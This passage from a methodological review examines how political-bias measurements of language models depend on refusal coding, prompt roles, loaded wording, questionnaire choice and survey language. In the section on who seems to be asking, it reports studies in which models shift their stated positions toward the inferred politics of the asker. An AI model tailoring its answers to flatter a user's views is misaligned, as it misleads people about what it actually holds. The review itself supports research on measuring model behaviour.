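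Röttger and colleagues found that refusals can depend on which side a user asks the model to take. Llama 3.1 8B refused most requests to write positively on 24 of the 212 issues, and most requests to write negatively on 4. This difference is not necessarily partisan, because the issues include fascism and domestic violence, which few people would want a model to praise. Researchers need to know which issues a model refused before they can interpret the difference.

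### Refusing for only one side

A model treats both sides alike if it refuses everything on a topic, but not if it refuses to discuss only one side's conduct. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 5,600 pairs of prompts about international conflicts. The prompts in each pair described the same act, such as an attack on civilians, but swapped the aggressor and the target. Another language model compared the two responses on five aspects, including wording and blame, and scored the differences from 0 to 15.

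Some models answered one version and rejected the premise of the other, for example by calling the described events factually wrong. Because the scenarios were hypothetical, rejecting the premise was another way of not answering. For pairs of countries in conflict or political tension, Qwen3.5-122B did this 22.3 percent of the time and Qwen3.5-397B 14.2 percent. The other five models did it at most 2.8 percent of the time.

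Qwen3.5-122B's average score on these pairs was 4.96. It fell to 3.56 when the researchers left out pairs with a refusal, and to 3.27 when they left out pairs with a rejected premise. Much of the uneven treatment therefore came from whether the model engaged with the scenario at all. Dropping these replies as missing data would have made the model look much more even-handed.

GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score of the seven, 2.87, partly because it often refused both versions. It refused only one version in just 3.8 percent of its pairs. The low score fairly describes how equally the model treated the two sides, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would analyse them if it answered.

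A model's refusals on an opinion survey could be related to politics even if its answers are balanced. For example, it might answer items about liberal proposals and refuse similar items about conservative ones. Researchers could check for this by writing matched items, such as one about a left-wing protest and one about a right-wing protest, and counting how often the model answers only one of the pair.

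### Reporting enough to recompute a placement

The most useful thing a study can publish is a table with one row for every attempt, giving the model, the item, the exact prompt, the full reply and the category the researchers assigned. Readers could then move balanced essays from "refusal" to "neutral", or count hedged stances at half strength, and recalculate the model's position. The table needs to include failed attempts because a final answer does not show whether the model gave it at once or after five refusals.

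Researchers need to report what options the prompt offered, what length limit they set and how accurately people or software sorted the replies. They need to report the same details for the human data. Suppose liberal answers count as −1 and conservative answers as +1, and 40 percent of a group gives the liberal answer, 20 percent the conservative one and 40 percent says "don't know". The group scores −0.33 if researchers drop the "don't know" answers and −0.2 if they code them as neutral. If they drop "don't know" for people but code it as neutral for models, people and models with identical answers would score differently.

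A study can quickly check whether the coding of refusals matters by reporting a model's score with refusals dropped, with refusals at the midpoint, and with all refusals coded as liberal or all as conservative. Suppose a model gives 40 liberal and 2 conservative answers to 46 items and refuses 4. Its score is −0.90 without the refusals, −0.91 if they are all coded as liberal, and −0.74 if they are all coded as conservative. If the average strong Democrat scores −0.6 on the same items, the model is to the left of that average under any coding. If the model had instead given 24 liberal and 2 conservative answers and refused 20, its score without the refusals would still be −0.85, but the extremes would be −0.91 and −0.04, and the comparison would depend on how the refusals were coded.

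## How role, wording and language move a model's position

Changing the prompt can change a model's replies, whereas changing how refusals are coded affects only its score. Human respondents answer a survey as themselves, but a model's answers depend partly on the role the prompt assigns. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore call the model positions they report role-conditioned, meaning that each describes the answers a model gives as a voter, a legislator or a judge and may not carry over to another role.

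### Which role matches a survey respondent

The CES doesn't ask respondents to play a role, so a prompt with no role copies the human procedure most closely. Telling the model to answer as a voter matches the population the survey covers but doesn't specify what kind of voter. Telling it to answer as a language model is the most literal equivalent of answering as oneself, but some models then decline to take a side. None of these prompts puts a model in the same situation as a person, so the best choice depends on what the researcher wants to claim. For a claim about what a user would read after asking a chatbot for its view, a prompt with no role is the closest match.

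To find out how much the choice matters, Aldahoul and colleagues gave the models 92 CES items from 2022 and 2024 again under five new prompts. Three kept the voter role but changed the verb in the instruction, one dropped the role, and one asked for an answer as an LLM. They compared the new answers with the originals using Cohen's kappa, and treated refusals and unclear replies as a third kind of answer. Kappa corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

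κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If a model supports half of the proposals under each prompt, unrelated answers would match half the time. A kappa of 0.7 then means that 85 percent of the answers match, since (0.85 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.7. The last column of the table applies this calculation to a 46-item survey.

| Change to the prompt | Average kappa, 33 models | Average kappa, all models with a figure | Answers changed out of 46, for the 33 models |
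|---|---|---|---|
| Different verb, same voter role | 0.765 | 0.669 | about 5 |
| No role | 0.717 | 0.615 | about 7 |
| "As an LLM" | 0.621 | 0.526 | about 9 |

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the positions are "essentially invariant" to the verb, but this describes some models better than others. GPT-4o's kappa averaged 0.960 across the three verbs, while Falcon 3's averaged 0.524. Random variation is unlikely to explain most of the changes, because most models' answers barely changed when the researchers repeated the same prompt.

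Kappa also doesn't show whether a model's position moved. Seven changed answers out of 46 would raise the average score by 0.30 on a scale from −1 to +1 if they all changed in the conservative direction, but would barely move it if four changed one way and three the other. Recomputing each model's position from the new answers would show whether it moved. On single issues with only a few items, even one changed answer can noticeably shift the position.

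The higher averages cover only the 33 of 43 models that took a stance on at least half of the items under every variation, so they exclude the models whose answer rate depended most on the prompt. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87 percent of the answers could be compared after the researchers changed the verb, but only 2 percent after they dropped the role.

A low kappa can mean that a model changed sides or that it stopped giving clear answers. Without the role, GPT-5.4 still gave a clear answer to nearly every item, but its kappa was 0.571. If it supported about half of the 90 proposals, it changed sides on roughly 22 of them. GPT-OSS 120B had a lower kappa, 0.490, but it mostly stopped giving clear answers instead of changing sides. On the items where it gave a clear answer both times, its kappa was 0.870.

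Dropping the role changed only slightly more answers than changing the verb did, so for most of the 33 models the voter role is probably not the main source of their liberal answers. The checks used only the voter prompt, so this result does not extend to the scales for Congress and the Court. Both the role and the items differ between scales, and either could explain why a model's rank changes. Giving the models the CES items in all three roles would isolate the effect of the role.

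### Who seems to be asking

A prompt can also suggest who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) changed only what the asker said about themselves. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered the 500 Pew items on which Democrats and Republicans differed most. Some prompts began with a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

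The researchers used OpinionQA's distance measure to check whether each answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers. For the 30 most partisan items, they also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| Stated asker | Items on which the model was closer to Democrats | How often models expected the asker to want the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
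| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The models also took the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that scores respondents on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. When the models weren't told who was asking, all six were left of centre. When they were told that a conservative Republican was asking, five moved to the right of centre and GPT-4o stayed on the left.

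Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a prompt that doesn't say who is asking still implies an asker. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94 percent of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. They attribute part of the usual left-leaning result to models giving the answer such a person would be likely to want.

The effect of the conservative asker is large, but the evidence about the usual prompt is weaker. A model that leans left might say the asker wants the Democratic answer simply because it rates that answer highest itself. Naming an asker who is neither a researcher nor a partisan is a more direct test. When the prompt mentioned an ordinary American answering a survey, the models' distance from Democrats rose by only 0.035, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican on the same 30 items. Mentioning a student doing homework made almost no difference.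 The left lean therefore does not seem to depend on the model assuming that the asker is an academic.

Törnberg and Schimmel also found that models that started further left moved further right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. They take this as a sign that models adapt to their audience. But any cue strong enough to bring all the models to similar positions, such as an instruction to sound conservative, would produce the same pattern. With only six models, the true correlation could also be anywhere from about zero to 0.98.

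Newer models still adapt to the user's stated politics. On the five-point scale that Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used, GPT-6 Luna's answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.68 points, close to the gap for Claude Haiku 5.5. Among the open-weight models the researchers tested this way (models with publicly released parameters), the gap ranged from 0.83 to 1.48 points.

### Loaded terms and different questionnaires

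Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also tested politically loaded terms, using pairs of questions about the same policy, one in each side's vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed a model's position in 16.9 percent of the pairs among seven open-weight models and 4.2 percent among three closed models.

The models behind those averages differed widely. When the models chose from fixed options, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9 percent of the pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9 percent. The two terms in a pair do not mean exactly the same thing, since calling migrants "illegal" makes a claim about them. Neutral rewording can change answers too. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asked each question in three paraphrased forms. Every model changed its stance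 at least once, and Mistral did so in 11 cases.

A model's position can also depend on the questionnaire. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, compared the Political Compass Test with political items from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. They put each of 89 statements to 11 models in 30 ways, combining ten introductions with three versions of the statement, one of them reverse-keyed.

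GPT-3.5 gave one answer on government assistance that is scored as right-wing and another that is scored as left-wing. It agreed with the Political Compass statement that people who can work but refuse to should not expect society's support, and then with the World Values Survey statement that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone.

This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the statements differ in content as well as wording. A person could consistently support a generous welfare state that excludes those who refuse work. Agreement with both could also reflect a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. The comparison across all the items is more informative. The two questionnaires' rankings of the 11 models had a Kendall's tau of 0.71 on economic issues and 0.60 on cultural ones. Tau is the share of pairs of models ranked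 in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. If there were no ties, 8 of the 55 pairs changed order on economic issues and 11 on cultural ones.

The Political Compass Test also made GPT-3.5 look further left than the World Values Survey did. Acquiescence is unlikely to be the cause. Törnberg and Schimmel classified 36 of the test's statements as right-wing and only 20 as left-wing, so a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content would move a respondent to the right.

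The choice of introduction affected base models most. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored moderately to the left when asked for its opinion and far to the right when asked to "please respond". Instruction-tuned models were generally more stable, with GPT-3.5 as the main exception.

### English, Spanish and French

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) tested five models on all 62 Political Compass statements in English, Spanish and French. The models answered each statement in a separate conversation, in four runs at temperature 0.5. The table shows their average economic scores on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

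| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

Every model stays on the economic left in English, Spanish and French, but their order changes. Mistral Large is the furthest right of the five in English and the furthest left in Spanish, which reverses the order of four of the ten pairs of models. On the social scale, GPT-3.5 goes from −3.87 in English to 0.31 in French, while the other four are more libertarian in both Spanish and French than in English.

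Levy Yeyati and colleagues resampled the statements to test whether just a few of them caused each shift. Thirteen shifts between languages kept the same sign in at least 90 percent of the resamples, and all but the weakest did so in at least 95 percent. The clearest shifts were also more than twice their standard deviation across runs.

Such a shift could occur because a model takes a different stance in French, or because the French statement means something different. Suppose a translator turns "the rich pay too little tax" into the French for "the rich pay far too little tax". A model with unchanged views would agree less often, and researchers would record a move to the right. In the two-parameter model, the translation has moved the item's cut point.

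To check whether the official Spanish and French translations explained the shifts, Levy Yeyati and colleagues replaced them with new machine translations from English. The Spanish wording changed on 55 of the 62 statements, but 12 of the 13 shifts kept their direction and again held up under resampling, so peculiarities of the official translations cannot explain most of the pattern. Both translations could still share a change in meaning. For instance, the French word *libéral* often suggests support for free markets, and two competent translators might both use it for "liberal".

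The researchers also reworded the questionnaires by machine-translating them into German and back. With the official versions, GPT-3.5's economic score was 2.13 points further right in Spanish than in English, but this difference disappeared with the reworded ones. Its rightward shift in French fell from 4.78 points to 2.59. Rewording the English questionnaire alone moved the economic scores of four models to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points. The runs were in separate sessions, so the rewording may not account for the whole change. Even so, rewording the English questionnaire appears able to move a score as much as most of the language changes did.

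A stronger design would use bilingual people as well as models. Researchers would randomly assign each person to one language and estimate each item's response function separately for each translation. They could then place the models using the parameters estimated from people who answered the same translation. If a model's position still changed with language, the cause could not be a shift in item meaning that affected people and models alike. Using several translations per language would show how much the choice of translation matters. The design assumes that bilingual people's politics do not change with the language of the survey, which would need testing.

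*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) found that language had little effect on models' positions. It tested 15 models on 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Six models answered consistently enough across different wordings to be included in the main analysis. Overall, the models' answers did not differ significantly between English and any of the other languages, although the models were more favourable to environmental protection in German, Spanish and Italian.

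They then trained two models toward the left or right using only English material. The models' answers moved by similar amounts in all five languages, which is good evidence that much of what produces a model's political answers is shared across languages. It doesn't prove that the models started at the same position in each language, because an equal shift would preserve any existing gap.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because Weeber and colleagues excluded models that were sensitive to wording and averaged over many more statements. The choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference, since GPT-3.5 appears in both studies. Model version, questionnaire and prompt may all contribute. A position measured in English is therefore a reasonable first guess for other Western European languages, but it isn't precise enough to rank models that are close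 together.

### Survey answers and written replies

Most users ask models to explain or write something rather than to choose between "support" and "oppose". Aldahoul and colleagues took the questions that US users had asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in political conversations and sent them to five newer models. Three other language models labelled each reply liberal, conservative or neutral, and the majority label counted. All three gave a valid label for 883 questions. The table shows the percentage of liberal replies minus the percentage of conservative ones.

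| Model | Neutral replies | Net liberal lean, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 80.8% | +6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.2% | +7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.4% | +12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6% | +14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.2% | +18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 64.4% | +23.5 |

All the models lean liberal, as they do on the CES, but most of their replies are neutral. A model that gives the liberal answer to nearly every survey item may therefore express no detectable stance in most political conversations.

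The judges' average kappa was only 0.38, so the exact figures are uncertain. A judge with liberal leanings might also classify some liberal replies as neutral. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral each had models among both the judges and the writers of the replies, although Aldahoul and colleagues say the two groups came from different companies.

The mix of topics also affects a model's measured lean. Sixty-six questions were about alternate histories involving the Nazis, and the judges called 59 percent of Grok's replies to them conservative. Those conservative replies make up about a third of Grok's total but have little to do with the policy questions in the CES. No Democrats or Republicans wrote replies to the same questions, so Mistral Large 3's lean of +23.5 cannot show whether it writes to the left of the average Democrat.

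A second experiment tests the link less directly. Aldahoul and colleagues selected models for their conservative or liberal survey positions on each topic, then had 1,523 people discuss policy proposals with them. When the models were not told to argue a side, participants moved no closer to those positions. Either the models did not express the positions clearly in conversation, or they did not persuade the participants.

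Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared chosen answers and written replies more closely by scoring both on the same five-point scale. For the seven open-weight models, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6 percent of cases. A model's chosen answers therefore give some indication of what it will write, but the two often differ on a particular issue.

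Errors in judging the text explain only part of the gap, since the judges' median score correlated at 0.85 with human ratings. The task may explain some of the rest. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared multiple-choice answers with open comments on politicians' social media posts and found that some comments addressed a side issue instead of the post's main claim. A model can then appear to change its stance when it has answered a different question.

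Written texts can have response styles too. In the Swedish study by Bruinsma and colleagues, no model wrote mostly against any neutrally worded proposal, and Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour of 50 of the 107 proposals. Because the proposals came from different political directions, this looks partly like a tendency to support whatever the prompt names, although the choice and wording of the proposals may also contribute. Open-ended tasks are closer to ordinary use, but researchers still have to balance them politically.

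### Wording effects in people

People's answers also depend on wording and on who is asking. Hill and Huber's experiments with party information are one example, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that phrases such as "wouldn't you agree" influence people's answers.

The effects of wording on models and on people do not always differ greatly in size. Across ten models and both answer formats, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that loaded terms moved the average answer by 0.74 points, nearly a fifth of the scale. In written replies, the three closed models moved by only 0.25 to 0.36 points, or 6 to 9 percent of the scale. In the 2022 polls, support for banning assault weapons differed by up to 14 percentage points, about a seventh of the possible range. The effects are hard to compare, however, because the polls differed in their samples as well as their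 wording, and the model study used terms chosen for their political associations.

The contrast between models and people is probably greater for the asker's identity. Törnberg and Schimmel compare their result, a swing of 28 to 62 percentage points, to interviewer effects, in which people adjust their answers to the person asking, but they give no human figure. Still, it would be very unusual for most Democrats in a survey to give Republican answers to a Republican interviewer.

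On a joint scale, the distance between people and models depends on a question's wording unless wording changes move both groups equally. For example, a loaded term that lowers support by ten points in both groups leaves the distance unchanged, but one that lowers only the model's support does not. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the earlier study of nine models found that training on human feedback made models less sensitive to changes that bias people and more sensitive to changes that do not. Researchers therefore cannot use the effects measured in one group to correct the other group's results.

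Pollsters measure the effect of wording with split-ballot experiments, which randomly give each half of a sample a different wording. Researchers could give both wordings to models, then compute the distance between the model and each human group separately for each wording. If a model is to the left of the average Democrat under both, that result doesn't depend on which of the two wordings was used, which a single questionnaire couldn't show.
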